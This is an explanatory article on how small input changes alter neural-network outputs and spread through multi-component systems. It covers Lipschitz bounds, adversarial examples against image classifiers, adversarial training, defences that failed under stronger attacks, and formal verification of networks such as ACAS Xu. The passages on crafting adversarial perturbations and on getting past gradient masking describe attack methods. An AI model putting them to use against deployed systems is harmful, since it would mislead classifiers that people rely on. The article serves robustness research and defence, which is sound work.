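# How small input changes alter AI outputs and spread through multi-component systems

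## What sensitivity is and how it passes between components

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes an input, such as a photograph or a written question, and returns an output, such as a label, an answer or a steering command. Its sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given change in the input. Most current systems use neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers that a training program fits to examples. A very small change in a neural network's input sometimes has a large effect on its output. For example, altering a photograph in a way no person would notice can change its label, and changing a punctuation mark in a question can change the answer. Few working systems consist of a single network. A program that recognises objects in camera images may pass its results to a program that plans a route, or one language model may write a summary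 that another uses as instructions. A change in one part's output then carries into the next part's input, and may grow, shrink or disappear there.

A perturbation is a small change to an input, whether made by an adversary, by accident or by rounding in a computer's arithmetic. A meaning-preserving change is one that leaves the correct answer the same, such as a paraphrase of a question. A component is a model, program or agent (a model that acts over several steps) whose output another part of the system uses as input. Propagation is the passing of a changed or wrong output from one component or step to the next.

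Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The system selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding, or decoding at temperature zero. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input to every later step, one different token can change the rest of the text.

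### Worst-case and average sensitivity

The usual measure of worst-case sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Take a function f and two inputs x and y from some stated set, and write ‖x − y‖ for the distance between them. The constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change that any such pair can show:

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all x ≠ y in the set

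("Sup", the supremum, is the ratio's maximum, or the upper limit it approaches without reaching.) A perturbation of size d therefore changes the output by at most L × d.

The function f(x) = 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The function x² has no finite constant over all numbers because it keeps getting steeper, but its constant between −10 and 10 is 20, so the definition needs a stated set of inputs. Luo (2025) notes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that self-attention, which language models use to relate each token to the others, has a finite constant within any bounded region but not over all possible inputs. Other standard components always shrink a change. Luo derives a constant of 1/4 for the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and 1/2 for the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

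The worst-case pair of inputs may never occur in practice. Average sensitivity, the mean response over typical inputs and typical perturbations, can be much lower than the worst case. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked both the largest and the mean steepness of networks over their training examples, and they warn that the mean alone cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant. Which figure matters depends on where the perturbations come from, because an adversary searches for the worst case and sensor noise does not. Even without an adversary, a good average can hide a group of inputs with high sensitivity, which matters to users whose requests all fall in that group. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a kernel, a low-level program that carries out part of a model's arithmetic,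 can match a reference version on over 98% of prompts overall while more than a fifth of the prompts in one slice of the data get a different greedy token.

### How a smooth score becomes a jump

Scores usually vary smoothly with the input, so halving a small perturbation roughly halves its effect on the score. Decisions based on those scores can change abruptly. If a car brakes whenever an obstacle score reaches 0.5, then scores of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite actions. Choosing the highest of several scores creates the same kind of abrupt change where the top two tie.

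The margin is the distance between the score of the chosen output and the score at which the system would choose another. A flip occurs when a perturbation changes the chosen class, token or action. Suppose the winning token leads its nearest rival by a margin m, and a perturbation of size d can change any score by at most L × d. In the worst case, the winner's score falls by that amount and the rival's rises by it, so no flip can occur if 2 × L × d is less than m. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* gives a tighter condition, in which the margin only has to exceed the difference between the largest and smallest score changes, because changing every score equally doesn't affect their order.

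A tiny perturbation therefore matters where the margin is tiny. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran a small language model on 100 mathematics problems in two number formats that round differently. The two outputs diverged on 59 of the problems. At the point of divergence, the median margin between the two leading tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the tokens were exactly tied. At matched points in the problems where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9. Rounding error had built up similarly inside the model in both groups, so the size of the error did not distinguish the two groups.

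A large Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a decision fragile. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the constant and every margin by ten, so no decision changes. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) proves this and concludes that predicting flips requires measuring the margin, the local sensitivity and the size of the perturbation together.

### Components in sequence

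Let a first component f have the constant L₁ and a second component g, which takes f's output as its input, the constant L₂. Two inputs x and y leave the first component at most L₁ × ‖x − y‖ apart. The second can stretch that distance by at most L₂, so

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂ × L₁ × ‖x − y‖

When components run in sequence, the Lipschitz constant of the whole chain is at most the product of the components' constants. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) applies this composition rule to constants that hold only over a stated set of inputs. This works provided that each component's set includes every output the previous component can pass to it.

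Suppose a sensor reading in a car shifts upward by 0.002. The first component multiplies the shift by 3, giving 0.006, and the second multiplies that by 4, raising the final score by 0.024. If the score was 0.02 below the braking threshold, the car now brakes. A shift of 0.001 would have raised the score by only 0.012, and the car would not have braked.

If a component added at the front averages four successive readings, and only one of them carries the shift, the shift shrinks to 0.0005, then grows to 0.0015 and 0.006, well short of the 0.02 needed for a flip. Averaging helps because it shrinks a disturbance in one reading but passes on in full any change that all four share, so the margin remains 0.02. A component that divided every number by four, with the threshold rescaled to match, would give no protection because it would shrink the margin along with the disturbance. Averaging also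 adds delay, since a real and sudden change takes four readings to register in full.

A threshold in the middle of a chain breaks the rule. Two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by a full step, so the ratio in the definition has no upper limit. One can still apply the product up to the threshold and compare the resulting change with the margin there. If the change doesn't flip the output, the difference disappears and the next component receives the same input as before. Otherwise, the next component receives a full-step change, however small the original change was.

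Components also make mistakes of their own. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds these to the calculation: if component k contributes an error of at most εₖ and multiplies what it receives by at most Lₖ, the error eₖ after it satisfies

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ × eₖ₋₁

Suppose each component in the example above, without the averaging, adds an error of up to 0.001. The bound is then 0.001 + 3 × 0.002 = 0.007 after the first component and 0.001 + 4 × 0.007 = 0.029 after the second. An early error passes through every later multiplication, so accuracy matters more at the start of a chain when the later components amplify. When one output feeds several components, the sum has to include every branch, as *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) does for groups of language-model agents.

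### Why the product overshoots

The composition rule gives an upper bound that is often far above the chain's actual sensitivity. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out that even when each component's constant is the best possible, their product need not be the best constant for the chain. The chain reaches the product only if the changes that one component amplifies most come out as the changes that the next amplifies most. For example, one component might stretch horizontal changes by a factor of 3 and leave vertical ones alone, while the next stretches vertical changes by a factor of 4 and leaves horizontal ones alone. The product of the constants is 12, but no change grows by more than a factor of 4 across the chain. The bound can also be loose because the second component is steep only for inputs that the first never produces.

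Both effects accumulate with depth, because each layer of a neural network counts as a component. In a toy network with two inputs, Khromov and Singh obtained a product of 389, while the steepest response among a million sampled points was about 144. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the product exceeded the steepest response found on data by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true constant lies between the two figures, since sampling can miss a steeper point, but a gap that large makes the product almost useless to an engineer. Computing the exact constant is impractical for large networks. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, and they work on tighter bounds that still take little computation.

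Sensitivity can also be measured instead of calculated. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) added random noise to the camera images of three robot-control models. Each model is a pipeline with a vision part, in two cases a reasoning part, and a part that outputs movements. Dividing the change in the movement by the size of the noise gave 0.56 for the first model, 1.84 for the second and 4.61 for the third. These ratios depend on the units for pixels and movements, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing them with 1. The third model reasons by running the same layers in a loop, and the composition rule suggests that more rounds should mean more amplification. For a deliberately chosen perturbation, the product calculation predicted a doubling between 8 rounds and 12, but the measured ratio was 1.005. This is consistent with the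 rule, which sets only an upper limit, but it shows that the limit can be a very poor forecast.

### Sensitivity, error and nondeterminism

A system can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a sensitivity of zero, because no perturbation can flip its output. Khromov and Singh similarly note that a network whose Lipschitz constant is close to zero everywhere is essentially useless. A flip can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. When such flips offset flips from right to wrong, a benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers doesn't show them.

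Sensitivity also differs from nondeterminism, which means that repeated runs on an identical input give different outputs. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, repeated runs within one number format were identical to the last bit, but the two formats produced different texts. The model was therefore deterministic in each format but sensitive to the difference between them. Conversely, a system that samples each token at random from its probabilities will vary from run to run, even if rewording the question hardly changes those probabilities. Running the same prompt twice therefore reveals little about sensitivity, which can only be measured by changing the input.

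### Small changes that ought to matter

"What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" differ by one short word, but any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight language models on such pairs. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model, did so about 40% of the time. This is harmful insensitivity, in which the output stays the same even though the change in the input alters the correct answer.

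The model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in that answer. A large margin over the other answers can stop a stray comma from changing the result, but it can also stop the word "not" from changing it when it should. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for most models on positive prompts and much worse accuracy on negated ones. A separate measure showed that the models' internal calculations did respond to the negation, but this often did not change the top answer.

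Image classifiers show the same two faults. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that networks were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to relevant ones. Reducing the first fault can worsen the second. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that training a model to withstand every perturbation up to a fixed size made it more vulnerable to the opposite attack, in which someone alters an image enough that people would label it differently but the model doesn't. The size of a change is a poor measure of whether it alters an image's meaning, because some changes within the limit are noise and others change what the image shows.

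## An image classifier misled by an invisible change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gives the wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each one that would produce a different label of their choice. The search, like training, uses gradients. A network's error on an image varies smoothly with the pixel values, so a program can compute the slope of the error with respect to every pixel. This gradient shows whether making a pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the error. Training uses gradients to change the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that the error falls, while the search keeps the weights fixed and changes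 the image.

The search succeeded for every image the team tried, on every network they studied. One was AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet labelled photographs of other things "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Random changes had far less effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as large left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

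Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks. Images designed to mislead one small digit classifier caused errors 20.3% of the time in another with fewer units, while somewhat larger random noise caused none. Attackers therefore don't always need access to the network they want to mislead. These shared errors also suggest that the weakness is more than an accident of one training run.

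*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known example. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Shifting the input values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. The network's confidence was higher for the wrong label than for the right one, so it gave no sign of the error.

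Some adversarial changes also work outside a computer. The AI company OpenAI describes an altered picture of a washer that a classifier labelled "safe" even after researchers printed it on ordinary paper and photographed it with a smartphone.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with simple addition. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding the results:

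score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If each input changes by a small amount ηᵢ, the score changes by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Someone who knows the weights can increase the score by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. With 1,000 inputs, weights of either 0.1 or −0.1, and changes of size 0.01, each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

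If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down, each one still shifts the score by 0.001, but about half of the shifts are upward and half downward, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so here it is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. If the score is 0.5 away from the point where the label changes, the aligned change is twice as large as it needs to be, while random noise would have to reach about 16 times its typical size. This is why random noise rarely changes the label, even though chosen noise with the same shift per input can. The Lipschitz constant describes the aligned case, and average sensitivity is closer to the random one.

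The gap grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an aligned change to all of them shifts a score of this kind about 388 times as far as a typical random change.

Even a classifier that computes a single weighted sum can have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and aligned changes raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were large, at a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits easily. Engineers build deep networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train, though the networks are not linear overall. A less linear design, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, still made errors on 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Networks of that design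 also performed poorly on ordinary variation between images.

When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually enlarged an aligned change, the scores moved along nearly straight lines and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier described adversarial examples as isolated pockets that random sampling would rarely find. Goodfellow's result suggests instead that the direction of the change is what matters. This may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) supports the emphasis on direction. It reported single, barely visible changes that caused errors when added to most natural images and also worked across different networks.

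*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The linear account predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. This rules out the strict form of the account. A weaker form remains possible, because a score can keep rising across many boundaries if its slope mostly keeps the same sign.

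The addition argument is also incomplete. More inputs allow a larger aligned change, but they may increase the margin too, and then a flip is no easier. The argument also does not explain why training gives weight to patterns that people never notice.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks use these patterns because they help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

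E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

Here E means the average over the data. A feature is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging perturbation δ from some allowed set:

E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary images but stops being useful when an adversary chooses how to perturb them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn to use both robust and non-robust features. A person might recognise a cat by its ears and tail, while a network might also rely on a faint texture common in photographs of cats. An adversarial change can replace that texture with one typical of another class while leaving the ears and tail intact.

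They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and replaced the original label with the new one. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and about 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images gave the new network almost no help, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

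In a response, Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of this accuracy, because the alterations affect them slightly too. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this problem by giving all images of one class the same new label, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then label real dogs as cats and do worse than guessing, but the new network scored 43.7%.

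Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with good resistance to adversarial changes. Their account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data pick up similar non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images also tended to make the most errors on adversarial examples made for the original network.

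These experiments show that non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features, and that a new network trained on those examples learns nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

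*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because the relabelling method extracts them from classifiers already trained on labels. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) disputes that they are always meaningless to people. Averaging the perturbations computed for several networks revealed recognisable shapes, such as a frog. These objections narrow the claim, but the relabelling result stands and is compatible with the addition argument. The weights respond to the features, and the addition explains how changes too small to see can trigger that response.

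### Distances in high-dimensional spaces

Other explanations start from the geometry of the input space. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used an artificial task in which the data lay on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. The trained models classified most randomly chosen points correctly, yet these points lay close to others that the models misclassified.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a more general result using a property of high-dimensional spheres. If a region covers at least half of such a sphere, almost every point outside the region is very close to it. Suppose the label "cat" covers less than half of the sphere. The other labels together then cover more than half, so almost every point labeled "cat" is a short distance from a point with another label, whatever the shape of the boundary between the labels.

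Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out the corresponding result for images, whose pixel values between 0 and 1 form a cube. Take a class whose label covers less than half of the cube. An image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

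1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and for ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. Spread over 150,528 values, a distance of 1 amounts to a change of about 0.0026 per value, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file.

Real photographs don't fill the cube evenly, because almost every point in it looks like static. Once U exceeds about 145, the formula gives a negative number at ε = 1 and guarantees nothing. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate a large share of their probability in a small volume. To test whether photographs meet such a condition, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the same images at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class's share of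 the space shrank rapidly, contrary to what the inevitability proofs assume, but adversarial examples still became easier to construct.

The number of inputs therefore affects the vulnerability, but the proofs don't explain why this happens with real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes high-dimensional geometry as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

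*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated how many independent directions the images of a class can vary in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural images of one class varied in about 10 directions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class varied in about 3,060. The set of images that the network confidently labels "cat" therefore includes vast numbers that look like static to a person, and almost any picture is close to some image in that set. Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions resisted adversarial changes better. This is a correlation, and the evidence that the extra directions cause the weakness comes from a simplified mathematical model.

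*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. The network's decision boundary runs close to the sheet, with shallow dimples around the images, so a short step away from the sheet is enough to cross the boundary. In the feature account, training can make a network robust by teaching it to rely on different features, whereas in the dimpled model, training deepens the dimples and moves the boundary further from the sheet, while leaving it in much the same place along the sheet.

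### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, replaces the loss on each image with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. For each batch of images, the training program holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbations that most increase the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The new weights are vulnerable to different perturbations, so the program must search again for the next batch.

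With a simple version of this method, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the addition argument, because random noise rarely comes close to the worst case. After adversarial training, the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. The test used the same one-step search as the training, so the result is weak evidence that the network would resist a more thorough search.

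A thorough search takes a lot of computation. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a ten-step search makes each weight update take roughly eleven times as much computation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites theoretical work in which robust training can require far more examples than ordinary training and, in some settings, more computation. In a leaderboard table that the security researcher Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, the two leading CIFAR-10 defences published in 2023 each used 50 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's own 50,000 training images.

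Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. According to the feature account, this happens because the network has to give up patterns that help it on ordinary data. But in the digit experiment, adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images, and Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

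### Defences that failed under stronger tests

Many other defences looked effective until someone tested them with a better attack. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. A lecture by Goodfellow (2016) lists more than ten failed defences, including added noise, error-correcting codes and combinations of networks. Two years earlier, he and his colleagues had combined twelve digit classifiers, and adversarial examples aimed at the whole group still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

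Such failures often occur because a defence blocks the search for adversarial examples without removing them. Gradient-based attacks use the slope of the network's score to find a perturbation. If a defence makes the score flat around every image but leaves the decision boundary in place, the gradient is zero and the search stops, although misclassified inputs are as close to each image as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. A tester can get past it with another method, such as computing perturbations for a similar network without the defence, since these often work on the defended network too.

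Adaptive evaluation guards against this mistake by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, so the tester designs an attack against its particular mechanism. This is a much harder test than reusing attacks that predate the defence, but it still depends on the tester's skill. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Only a certified bound removes that uncertainty, by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the network's classification of the image.

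AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, which makes results easier to compare. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool for RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Because a fixed set can't be designed for every new defence, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

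*Auto-ART* (2026) adds automatic checks for masked gradients. One check compares an attack with full access to the network to an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Full access should help, so the result is suspicious if the output-only attack does better. *Auto-ART* also repeats its tests with several measures of the size of a change, because a network that resists tiny changes to many pixels may fail when an attacker makes larger changes to a few.

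### Robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they report the share still classified correctly under a set of attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower it.

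*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks tested on the same data. The table gives the most robust network in each category. The last column shows how much ordinary accuracy that category's networks lost on average, compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

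| Data and limit on the change | Highest robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

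Adversarial training greatly improves robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The most robust network, in the table's first row, still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. It gets about 6% of all the images wrong without any attack and classifies about another 18% correctly until someone alters them.

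Comparing adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary ones exaggerates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks often use newer designs or more data. The last column corrects for this, but about half of its comparisons use a related design because no published figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points across the four categories.

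Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 defence published in 2023 had a robust accuracy of 71.07%, about 4 points below the current record. When Bunzel consulted RobustBench in July 2026, the newest network listed was from 2024, so later defences may have done better without appearing there. The figures cover only small changes to pixel values, so they don't show how accurate the same networks would be with blur, bad weather or unfamiliar scenes.

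Models that combine vision and language appear to share the weakness. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a written description, was trained on a very large collection of images and text instead of a fixed list of labels. Earlier work had found adversarial examples for it. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matched strongly to a description varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. A description made of random letters gave a similar result. This suggests that broader training data didn't bring CLIP's matches much closer to human judgment, but these dimension counts can't be compared with the robust accuracy percentages in the table.

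## Proving that a small change cannot alter the output

Verification can provide a certified bound because it covers every input in a stated set. The set usually contains far too many inputs to test individually, but a trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a program can calculate what those operations do to a whole range of values.

### A collision-avoidance system small enough to check

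ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified flight hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates a verification program of the same name on these networks.

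Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

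A network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that a network never advises its aircraft "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards it. They defined this situation as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings and high speeds for both aircraft. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours of total computing time. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the proof covers every case within the defined limits, including those that fall between the simulated ones.

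Reluplex searches for a counterexample, here an input in the stated range for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Every condition in the search is linear except the ReLUs, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can solve a set of linear conditions or prove that no solution exists. Each ReLU has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive or negative, and is linear within each. Checking every combination of cases for 300 units could require solving 2³⁰⁰ linear problems. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then correcting them. It splits the problem into two cases only after five corrections to the same unit. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

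Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can become impractically slow. Reluplex took more than four and a half days to check one property on 41 networks, and it timed out on the remaining four. In another case, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same kind of discrepancy, which the developers could correct by retraining the network.

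### Interval bounds worked out by hand

A much cheaper method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the network chooses the label "cat" whenever s is above 0.75. If both inputs equal 1, then h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and s is 2, so the label is "cat". Now let each input change by up to 0.5, so both lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

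The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and the ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the ReLU raises the lower end to 0. The score is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

For a layer of any size, the lower end of each output range comes from multiplying positive weights by the lower ends of the input ranges and negative weights by the upper ends. The upper end comes from the same calculation with the lower and upper ends of the input ranges swapped.

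The lower bound of 0 is below 0.75, so the calculation proves neither that the label stays the same nor that it can flip. A score of 0 would require h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, but h₁ is 1 only if both inputs are 0.5, and h₂ is 1 only if x₁ is 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the two hidden units as independent, although they share the same inputs. The lowest score that any allowed input produces is 1, so the label does stay the same.

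This looseness can grow rapidly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds at some layers of handwritten-digit classifiers. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### Tighter bounds and case splits

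A method called CROWN reduces the looseness by expressing the bounds as formulas in the original inputs. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other unit could be in either case, and CROWN encloses it between straight lines. When x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ is never above the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives

s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

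The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.5, where it equals 0.5. This is better than 0 but still below 0.75.

Branch-and-bound verification splits the problem at the uncertain ReLU. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 1. Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, so no allowed change can flip the label.

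In a larger network, each case may need further splits, and each round of splits can double the number of cases. The verifier stops splitting a case once its bounds are tight enough, then works on the remaining cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. This method is complete, meaning it would always reach an answer with unlimited time. Interval bounds and CROWN without splitting are incomplete because they sometimes return "unknown". Both kinds of method are sound in principle, meaning they never declare a false property proved.

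The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, memory limits the size of the networks it can handle, because the weights and the matrices that describe the bounds normally have to fit on one processor. They divided the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory use on wide networks by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds.

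### From one decision to a whole flight

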